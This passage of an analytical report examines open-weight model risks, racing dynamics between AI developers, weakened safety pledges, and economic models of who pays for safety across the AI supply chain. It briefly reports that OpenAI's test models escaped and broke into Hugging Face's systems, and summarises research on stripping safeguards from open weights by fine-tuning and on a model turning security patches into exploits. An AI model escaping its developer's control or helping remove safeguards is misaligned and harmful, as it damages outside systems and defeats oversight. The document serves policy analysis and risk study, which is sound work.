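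AISI regards the gap as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without safeguards.

### Do safeguards survive modification?

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a research review, warns that removing safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when a model resists thousands of steps of retraining. Researchers have designed defences against this, with limited success. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports attacks on two prominent defences that succeeded in 16% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark.

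*A Few Steps Further* (2026), which surveys fifteen defences, explains that the attacker decides how long to keep training, so a defence that holds for the length of the researchers' test may fail soon afterwards. An attacker who can run 100 rounds of training can usually run 1,000. Even harmless fine-tuning can make safeguards less reliable (*TamperBench*, 2026), so a company that adapts a model to its own paperwork may weaken them without knowing it.

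Bengio and colleagues report that leaving dangerous material out of the training data prevents harmful retraining about ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove knowledge that doctors or researchers need. Moonshot took a related approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Few developers publish evidence that outsiders could use to judge such steps. The review of open problems found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss from August 2025, whose developer had reported testing it against deliberate harmful retraining before release.

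Some models will help with dangerous tasks without being modified. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), however, found that the model refused most plainly malicious requests. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than US models did.

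Misuse of modified models already causes harm. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

### How much danger do open weights add?

A model with no new capabilities adds little danger, even if people can easily remove its safeguards. Researchers call this added danger marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends measuring it against both proprietary models and existing tools, and notes that most evaluations still don't do so systematically.

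Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with three Chinese open-weight models and with a version of its closed o3 that it had trained to comply with any request, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models did about as well. On that test, gpt-oss added little to what anyone could already download.

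The comparison with o3 is less reassuring because OpenAI used the fully compliant version to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. If safeguards and account bans stop many attackers, they get less from the closed model than this upper limit, and the open model adds more. How much open weights add therefore depends partly on how well closed services block misuse.

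Even an accurate measurement of added risk can mislead if each developer uses the previous release as its baseline. Suppose every new open model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 5% over what earlier models allowed. Each developer could truthfully call its addition small, yet after 14 releases the chance would have almost doubled (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98). Bengio and colleagues also raise the concern that small increases compound.

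Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that, in an experiment, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. A closed provider might notice a customer doing this, but an attacker using open weights could do it without anyone else knowing.

### What open weights do for safety

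Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, requires access to model weights. Bengio and colleagues add that more people can study an open model and find its flaws, that speakers of minority languages can adapt it, and that users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. A hospital or ministry that runs its own copy also avoids depending on a single supplier, because no developer can alter that copy, withdraw it or raise its price.

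It is often cheaper too, for attackers as well as defenders. At advertised prices, a full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's escaped test models broke into its systems in July. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Delangue seems right about defenders like Hugging Face, which employs people who work with AI models every day, and Papadatos seems right about hospitals, most of which would have to wait for a supplier to build the defence for them.

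### Does integration contain capability?

An integrated firm can keep its weights on its own machines, so it has fewer places to guard than a closed developer that rents from several clouds and has to put its weights on other companies' machines. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Stolen weights could be worse than published ones, since the thief would get a more capable model and could remove its safeguards. The July incident also showed that a closed model can do damage outside its developer's systems without being stolen.

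Rivals can copy a model's abilities without access to its weights by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Owning chips and data centres doesn't prevent this, because the imitator only needs access to the service. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes accusations of distillation against Chinese developers from US security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's gains came from its own architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had tightened their defences. But K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 and would have kept anything K3 had learned by imitation, so its improvement is weaker evidence for Moonshot's claim than it seems. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness on the hardest cyber tasks. If so, a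 service that blocks dangerous answers would keep some of those skills from imitators, whoever owns its data centres.

Other integrated firms besides Alibaba publish weights. Epoch AI's data include open-weight models from Google, and Amazon has the leading American open-weight model on Raschka's measure. A cloud company can give a model away and still earn money from the machines that run it. Integration makes it easier for a firm to contain its models if it wants to, but it can also make releasing the weights more profitable.

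### Do the warnings protect revenue?

American developers that sell access to closed models have a commercial reason to warn against open ones. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the warnings come as cheaper Chinese models erode these developers' lead. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year. The Next Web reports that Anthropic used to complain mainly about theft of its intellectual property and now gives safety as its main worry about open weights.

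Restricting open weights would protect the American developers' sales, which is a good reason to check their warning but doesn't make it false. AISI, CAISI and SaferAI sell no models, and all three found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did little to stop offensive cyber work. CAISI is the least detached, since it is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Their results support the concern about safeguards but don't settle whether governments should restrict open weights. AISI says the benefits of open weights are real and recommends combining better training, safeguards, audits and access controls.

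## Does competition between AI developers reduce their spending on safety?

Rented compute and open-weight models help more companies compete with the leading developers. Precautions use time, staff and chips that could go into a better model, so a developer with close rivals may decide to take fewer of them. In several formal models, competition reduces precautions, though in others rivals hold back if the danger is high enough and they can see what the others are doing. Some developers have weakened their safety promises and cited competition as a reason. It is harder to show that competition has reduced their safety spending, because a company can change a promise without changing its budget.

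### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. They use five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- *µ* is the highest capability a team can have.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
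- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

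Taking full precautions lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At µ = 1, dropping every precaution raises a team's score by as much as the largest possible capability gap between two teams. At µ = 10, cutting corners makes little difference to who wins.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both choose the same s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A successful win is worth e more to it than a rival's successful win, and success has probability s, so it gains ε × se/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now ε more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/2. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

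se/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e)

With µ = 1 and e = 1, s is 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both teams would be better off if both took full precautions, since each would then win safely half the time, for an average payoff of 0.5. At s = 1/2, half of those wins end in disaster, so the average payoff falls to 0.25.

For any number of teams the formula becomes s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it loses less by making its own AI more dangerous and takes fewer precautions. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster at µ = 1:

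| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams, more enmity between them (e), and more information about capabilities all raise the danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its margin over the runner-up divided by e. If the margin is 0.3 and e = 1, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.3, because the runner-up could overtake it only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain.

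Adding teams makes disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, in which case it makes disaster less likely. At µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take large risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

*Racing to the Precipice* depends on a few strong assumptions. In its model, precautions only slow a team down, and never improve its product or attract customers. The race has a single finish, so a team can't recover by improving its product later. Each team also chooses its safety level once, and can't respond when a rival takes fewer precautions.

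There is some evidence that people who are losing a race take more risks. In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponents' earlier actions. They had no boards, lawyers or customers, so this is at best suggestive evidence about companies.

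### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any moment. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they pace themselves, and a firm too far ahead of safety pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pacing can sustain itself, because a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

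When the firms start level with safety, pacing pays better than racing if the yearly hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow if they race side by side. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety moves at half the firms' top speed, pacing pays better once the hazard reaches about 10% a year. Ruling out racing can take a higher hazard, because one firm may still be tempted to sprint ahead.

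Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, whereas in the 2013 model knowledge of rivals usually raises the danger. A firm that can hide its progress until release can build a lead before its rival reacts. AI companies use systems internally that they have not released, which is a reason to expect less restraint than the model with open information predicts.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supplier and the firms that build on its AI, and finds that adding suppliers lowers fees without changing total investment in safety.

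### How the structure of the stack matters

A modular stack lowers the cost of entry and so can add rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates what extra rivals might do. Each lab spends a fixed 5% of its compute on safety and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. With two labs, each puts 11% of its compute into capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three labs, the capability share rises to 50% and the chance of catastrophe to 75%. With four, they rise to 95% and 81%. Each lab ignores the part of the danger that falls on the others, and each new lab is another competitor to take business from.

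The levels are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it. With a starting figure of 25%, racing still adds risk, but the gap between racing and a common speed limit falls from 69 percentage points to 21. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry moves some of its spending from safety to speed.

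An entrant adds pressure only if it is close enough to win. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on its margin over the runner-up, so a distant fifth company doesn't affect them. A company that starts from an open-weight model, a few months behind the best closed ones, is a much closer rival than a company starting from nothing. But most firms that adapt open-weight models are trying to sell products, not to build the most capable model.

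In theory, openness could also slow the race. If every lab published its findings at once, no lab could get ahead by speeding up, and Gan's labs would slow to the pace they would choose together. Publishing weights is far less open than this, because the weights usually come out after the developer has had a head start, and the research behind the next model stays private.

An integrated firm such as Google still competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, but integration may change how much it gains by winning compared with what it already has. In Gan's model, if the prize for winning is worth as much as the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins, the labs put 8% of their compute into capability research and the risk is 49%. The risk rises to 75% if the prize is worth three times as much as that business, and to 81% if it is worth nine times as much. A firm with large profits elsewhere should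 therefore be more cautious, and it can pay for precautions without asking investors.

But the calculation assumes that the existing business is secure whoever wins. A rival's better AI assistant could take customers from Google's search engine, so Google may also have more to lose by waiting. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on the size of the market.

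Developers without other profits depend on investors who want a return. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even a company founded for safety has to act like a profit maximiser to keep raising the money it needs. This probably applies more to Anthropic than to Google, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists both in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) as having weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. It also lists OpenAI and Meta, so the group includes both the most integrated developer and the most modular one.

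### Pledges to pause

Bengio and colleagues conclude that competition sharpens the trade-off between speed and safety and may put cautious firms at a disadvantage. They also find only limited evidence on whether voluntary measures work in the long term.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, promised to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced that promise on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to follow alone. Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in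 which the least careful developers set the pace if the careful ones stop.

Anthropic's explanation for changing its policy concerns the future, since it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In a post published with the policy, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to implement. It added that it had introduced its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse at a reasonable cost. Rivalry therefore contributed to the decision, by Anthropic's account, but these statements provide no evidence that it had already made safety unaffordable.

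One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the widely read AI blog thezvi, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. This is much weaker than a duty to pause, because it gives outsiders nothing to hold the company to.

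The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such a case, it will match them or wait until it can. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Fudenberg and Koh find the same obstacle to restraint when firms hide their progress.

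### Clauses about rivals' conduct

Other developers have kept their safeguards but reserved the right to relax them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared their risks with those of competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

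Under a clause added in April 2025, which is among the clearest of its kind, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, though it can still relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

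There is a reasonable marginal-risk argument for clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival lacks them, since safeguards may protect nobody if an equally dangerous model is already available without them. Williams and colleagues object that a company can't easily measure a rival's capabilities or see all of its safeguards, so it may relax its own by mistake. Some harms also grow with the number of people exposed. If one company's model sometimes gives bad advice to suicidal users, a second company that drops its protections puts its own users at risk too. They add that a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

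OpenAI's last condition limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but the limit depends on another developer's. If every developer adopted the same rule, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. These clauses show what companies allow themselves to do, but not whether any company has used one.

The evidence on shorter testing is weaker. The Decoder mentions reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If those reports are right, pressure to release quickly is a plausible cause. But OpenAI was also moving to automated tests backed by in-depth reviews, which could take less time without being less thorough. Fortune (2025) reports a related criticism, that OpenAI's April 2025 framework made previously mandatory testing for disinformation voluntary.

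### The dilemma of July 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. They wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also spoke of a need to pace development.

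The signatures show what informed insiders believe about their employers. They don't prove that a company that slowed down would lose its position, and a company that wants to keep going has an interest in saying it has no choice. OpenAI's conduct is a partial counterexample. After its test models broke into Hugging Face, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training. This shows only that a leading developer can stop alone for a while, because a pause after an embarrassing accident is much easier to defend to investors than an open-ended one.

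If competition between AI developers is a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so only a binding rule would stop them. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a company prefers to pace if it expects its rival to do the same, so reliable information about the rival might be enough to prevent a race. Anthropic's conditional promises make more sense in this second case. The Future of Life Institute points out that developers' calls for a pause all depend on companies in several countries stopping together, on terms that nobody has defined.

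On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Meeting to agree on such a limit would raise antitrust questions.

Gan's model also suggests that more safety spending may achieve less than it seems to. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but the labs would respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. Adding a common speed limit would bring the risk to about 4%. If only one lab slowed to that speed, it would achieve only about 27% of what the common limit achieves.

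### What pulls the other way

Developers can also compete on safety. Williams and colleagues say that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and can limit the damage to a company's name after an accident. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later copied its type of filter against biological weapons. The frameworks do exist, but this account of Anthropic's influence is its own.

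*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds reputation to a race model. Two teams share each round's market in proportion to their speed, and a team that ignores safety earns nothing that round if the public finds out. If, for illustration, ignoring safety doubles a team's speed, its share against a careful rival rises from a half to two-thirds. Ignoring safety then raises its expected earnings for that round only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. Reputation therefore works best against faults that customers can notice. It does much less to deter hidden flaws, or flaws in a model that the developer uses only internally.

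Large customers can push developers to strengthen or weaken their safety practices. A bank or hospital has good reason to demand evidence that a model is reliable. But the Future of Life Institute reports that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and that Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance and lost the contract.

Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, and the number of such cases has multiplied. These lawsuits give developers a financial reason to spend more on protecting vulnerable users, because the harm can be traced to a particular victim, date and recorded conversation. They do less to encourage spending on preventing rare catastrophes, because the damage could exceed what a developer is able to pay.

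## Who pays for safety when model and product come from different firms?

When a chatbot gives a customer harmful advice, the customer usually blames the company that sells the chatbot, even if another company developed the model. The developer could often have prevented the harm more cheaply, because one improvement to a model reaches every product that uses it. But the developer receives only part of what the improvement is worth to the firms it supplies, so it may decide not to improve the model.

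Suppose a fix would cost a developer 6 and save each of three deployers 4 in complaints and refunds. The total saving is 12, so the fix is worth making. The developer can charge more for a better model, but the deployers bargain, and the developer ends up with only a third of the saving. It would recover 4 and lose 2 overall, so it doesn't make the fix. If one firm owned the developer and all three deployers, it would spend 6, save 12 and make the fix.

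The three deployers could solve this by paying for the fix. If each gave the developer 3, the developer would profit by 3 and each deployer would still gain 1. But each deployer benefits whether or not it contributes, so it would rather let the other two pay. The developer also has to do the work before it negotiates the next contract, and by then the deployers have no reason to reimburse the 6 it has spent.

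With five deployers, the total saving is 20, and a third of that is 6.67, which covers the cost. A developer with many customers should therefore be more willing to pay for general improvements than one with few.

The problem is older than AI. *Quality choice and vertical integration* (Economides, 1999) compares one monopolist that makes both parts of a product with two monopolists that make one part each. The product is only as good as its worse part, like a phone call that passes over two companies' lines. A single owner keeps all the extra revenue from better quality, while separate firms each keep only some of it and so choose lower quality. In one numerical example, quality is 11% lower under separate ownership, and the price is about 19% higher because each firm adds its own mark-up. This result assumes that neither firm has rivals and that customers can see quality and will pay for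 it, which is often untrue of safety.

### Harm to outsiders

A single owner has no financial reason to consider harm that it doesn't pay for. Suppose the fix costs 6 and saves each of the three deployers only 1, but also prevents 10 worth of harm to people outside these firms, such as losses from frauds written with the model. The total benefit to society would be 13, but the separate developer would recover only 1 and the single owner would save only 3, so neither would make the fix. If the law made the firms pay for the frauds, the single owner would save 13 and make the fix. A separate developer that still recovered only a third of the savings would receive about 4.3 and decline.

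*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that when a deployer verifies an AI system's work, the deployer pays the full cost, while the whole economy gains precedents, tools and knowledge about safety. The paper assumes there are so many deployers that each one's share of the benefit is negligible, and in that extreme case nobody checks anything. Real deployers also check to protect their own customers, so the prediction is too bleak, but they probably still check less than would be best for everyone.

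### When deployers compete

A race between developers can reduce precautions, but competition between deployers may increase them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy of Sofia University, models one provider (the developer) and several competing deployers. Its example is a group of travel agencies that use the same model to answer customers. The chatbot may give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then pays a fine or loses some of its reputation. The firms act in this order:

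1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give the model.
2. The provider negotiates a fee with each deployer separately.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The deployers choose how much to sell, and the market sets the prices.

Tsoy measures safety training in examples. If the provider uses *n* examples and a deployer adds *k* of its own, the deployer's product has an effective safety level of

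k + n^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1, because general data helps a travel agency less than data about its own customers. Accidents become rarer as this level rises, with diminishing returns.

Each deployer's best choice is to aim for a target level, *T*, by adding T − n^ρ examples, or none if the provider has already reached the target. The target is higher when accidents cost more, when the market is larger and when data is cheaper. As long as the deployers are still adding training, a provider that does little leaves the product just as safe but makes safety more expensive, because every deployer has to pay for work that the provider could have done once.

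Suppose there are 30 deployers, the target is 20, ρ is 1/2, and data costs everyone the same. If the provider keeps a third of the gain through a flat fee, it uses 25 examples under Tsoy's formulas. These are worth 5 to each deployer, which adds 15 of its own, so the firms use 475 examples altogether. The cheapest arrangement is for the provider to use 225 examples, which are worth 15 to each deployer, and for each deployer to add 5. Every product is then just as safe, but the firms use only 375 examples. Because the provider uses too few examples in the first case, the industry uses 100 more than it needs to, or about a quarter more.

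If the provider does so much safety work that deployers add none, the product's safety depends entirely on the provider, so the product is less safe when the provider underinvests.

Competition raises the safety level that deployers aim for. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The industry as a whole doesn't gain when customers move between firms, so competing deployers invest more in safety than would maximise the combined profit of all the firms. With three deployers whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and accident costs that halve each time the safety level doubles, the target is 29% above the level that maximises combined profit.

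Industry profit is a poor guide to what the public needs. If the calculation also includes what consumers gain from buying the product, deployers invest too much only when competition is intense, which takes at least eight deployers at the same similarity of 0.5. Neither calculation includes injuries to consumers, but an extension of the model does. Including them usually raises the best level of safety. It can lower that level when training can't prevent most of the harm, because a product that is more expensive to provide sells less and so hurts fewer people.

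Despite this result, adding deployers doesn't necessarily make each product safer, because more rivals leave each firm with smaller sales over which to spread the cost of safety. At the same settings, going from two deployers to ten lowers the deployers' target by a third. The provider collects fees from all of them, so it has a reason to do more as their number grows. With enough deployers, the provider's extra work outweighs their lower target.

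Price competition may also discourage deployers from improving their products. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) models one provider and two competing deployers that fine-tune its model. Lower prices reduce what a deployer earns from fine-tuning, so it does less. This work can be expensive. A team of lawyers and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 questions for CoCounsel, a legal assistant. In the model, policies that strengthen price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while policies that strengthen competition on quality always help them.

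Qian and colleagues study quality in general, not safety. Their result probably applies to safety when buyers can judge it, but they note that buyers can't easily predict how often an AI product will make things up. If buyers can't tell which travel agency has the safer chatbot, an agency gains fewer customers by making its own safer, although it still saves on fines.

### Who bears the cost of accidents?

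Tsoy assumes that only deployers pay when something goes wrong, so the provider gains from safety only because deployers will pay higher fees for a safer model. Contracts give this assumption some support. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites data from the contract-analysis company TermScout showing that 88% of AI vendors limit their own liability, compared with 81% of online software vendors generally. Only 38% of AI vendors limit the customer's liability, compared with 44% of online software vendors.

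A limit on liability still leaves the vendor with something to pay, and a developer whose model embarrasses one customer may lose others. The assumption also doesn't fit a developer that sells directly to the public. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so it is both the developer and the deployer in a lawsuit over ChatGPT.

The assumption matters less than it seems, at least within the model. If the law moved part of the existing cost from deployers to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to match, and safety would stay the same. This result depends on the firms renegotiating freely. The model covers only ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes, and it assumes that AI doesn't drive any of the deployers out of business.

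In this model a minimum safety standard never makes the finished product less safe. A standard for the finished product has an effect only if it is above the deployers' target, in which case the deployers meet it and the provider does at least as much as before. A standard for the provider makes the product safer only if it takes the provider past the deployers' target, but a weaker one can still save money. In the case with 30 deployers, requiring the provider to use 225 examples would leave safety at 20 and save the industry 100 examples.

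Very strict standards could lead deployers to stop using the model or the provider to leave the market. A regulator could instead raise fines, which increases safety but reduces profits, or subsidise the provider's training and recover part of the money by taxing the firms that benefit. All these results assume that the regulator can enforce its rules perfectly.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

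Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak rule can do harm. They extend their earlier *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), which modelled the bargain between a company that makes a general-purpose technology and the firms that adapt it, by adding a regulator. In the simplest version there is one general producer and one specialist, and they act in this order:

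1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for the producer, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The producer brings the technology to safety level *x*, at a cost of x².
4. The specialist raises it to level *y*, at a cost of (y − x)².
5. The product earns revenue of *y*, which the firms share.

Either firm can also walk away, in which case both get nothing.

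Suppose the two firms split the revenue evenly and there is no rule. The specialist receives half of any extra revenue, and each further step in safety costs it more than the last, so it adds 1/4 whatever the producer does. The producer adds 1/4 for the same reason. The product's safety level is then 1/2, and each firm earns 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16, or 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and holds only the specialist responsible. The firms already reach 0.50, but this rule lowers the product's safety to 0.49. The producer can now contribute nothing, leaving the specialist to do all the work or walk away. The specialist does the work because it earns 0.245 and spends 0.2401. The producer also receives 0.245, more than it earned before, without spending anything.

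The 0.49 figure comes from the paper, where the firms also renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the rule. The producer then does half the work and takes almost 88% of the revenue, and the specialist makes no profit.

The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but a weaker rule can reduce safety further. If the firms still split revenue evenly, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the producer stop working on safety, and the product's safety falls to the minimum. A minimum of 0.38 therefore reduces safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the producer earns more by continuing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms receive part of the revenue, some minimum below the unregulated level will reduce safety. In their simulations, the range of harmful rules is wider when the producer's share is larger.

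A stronger rule for the specialist alone raises safety, but at the specialist's expense. With a minimum of 0.6 and an even split, the producer builds only about 0.05, just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing, and the specialist makes no profit.

Rules for both firms can do better. Suppose the producer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1. Each firm then earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, a third more than without rules, and the product is twice as safe. The firms can't reach this outcome without rules. If the producer built 0.5 voluntarily, the specialist would still add only its usual 1/4. The specialist would earn 0.3125 and the producer only 0.125, so the producer wouldn't build that much.

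The rules work because each firm can rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some companies ask for regulation. The minimums still have to be moderate, because doubling both would eliminate both firms' profits.

The paper also simulates firms that choose how much to spend on both performance and safety. When the rule applied only to the specialist, the producer spent only on performance and left safety to the specialist. A developer in the producer's position could contribute nothing to the safety of the finished products and still truthfully say that they all met the legal standard.

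### Why the two models disagree

The models differ mainly in what the deployer does when the developer supplies less safety.

| | Tsoy | Laufer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | One provider and several competing deployers | Usually one producer and one specialist |
| Reason to invest in safety | Accidents cost deployers money | Safer products earn more |
| When the firms agree terms | After the provider invests | Before the producer invests |
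| If the developer does less | Deployers fill the gap, up to their target | The specialist adds the same amount, so safety falls |
| Weak rule for deployers alone | No effect | Can lower safety |

Tsoy attributes the backfiring result to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost formula and to the lack of competition between deployers in their model. The cost formula explains much of the result because it makes each further step more expensive for the specialist. Without a rule, the specialist therefore adds a fixed amount instead of making up for whatever the producer left undone.

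Neither paper tests its model against real firms, and which one fits better probably depends on the safety flaw. A travel agency can train its chatbot not to give legal advice. It can do much less about a jailbreak that works on the underlying model, because it has no access to the weights, so the product is less safe if the developer does less. Both papers also assume that a deployer can only add safety, but even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

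A regulator that doesn't know which of the two economic models applies has a reason to set standards for developers as well as deployers. In Tsoy's model, a moderate standard for the developer does no harm and may save money. In the other model, it prevents the developer from leaving all the safety work to the deployer.

### What one owner would change

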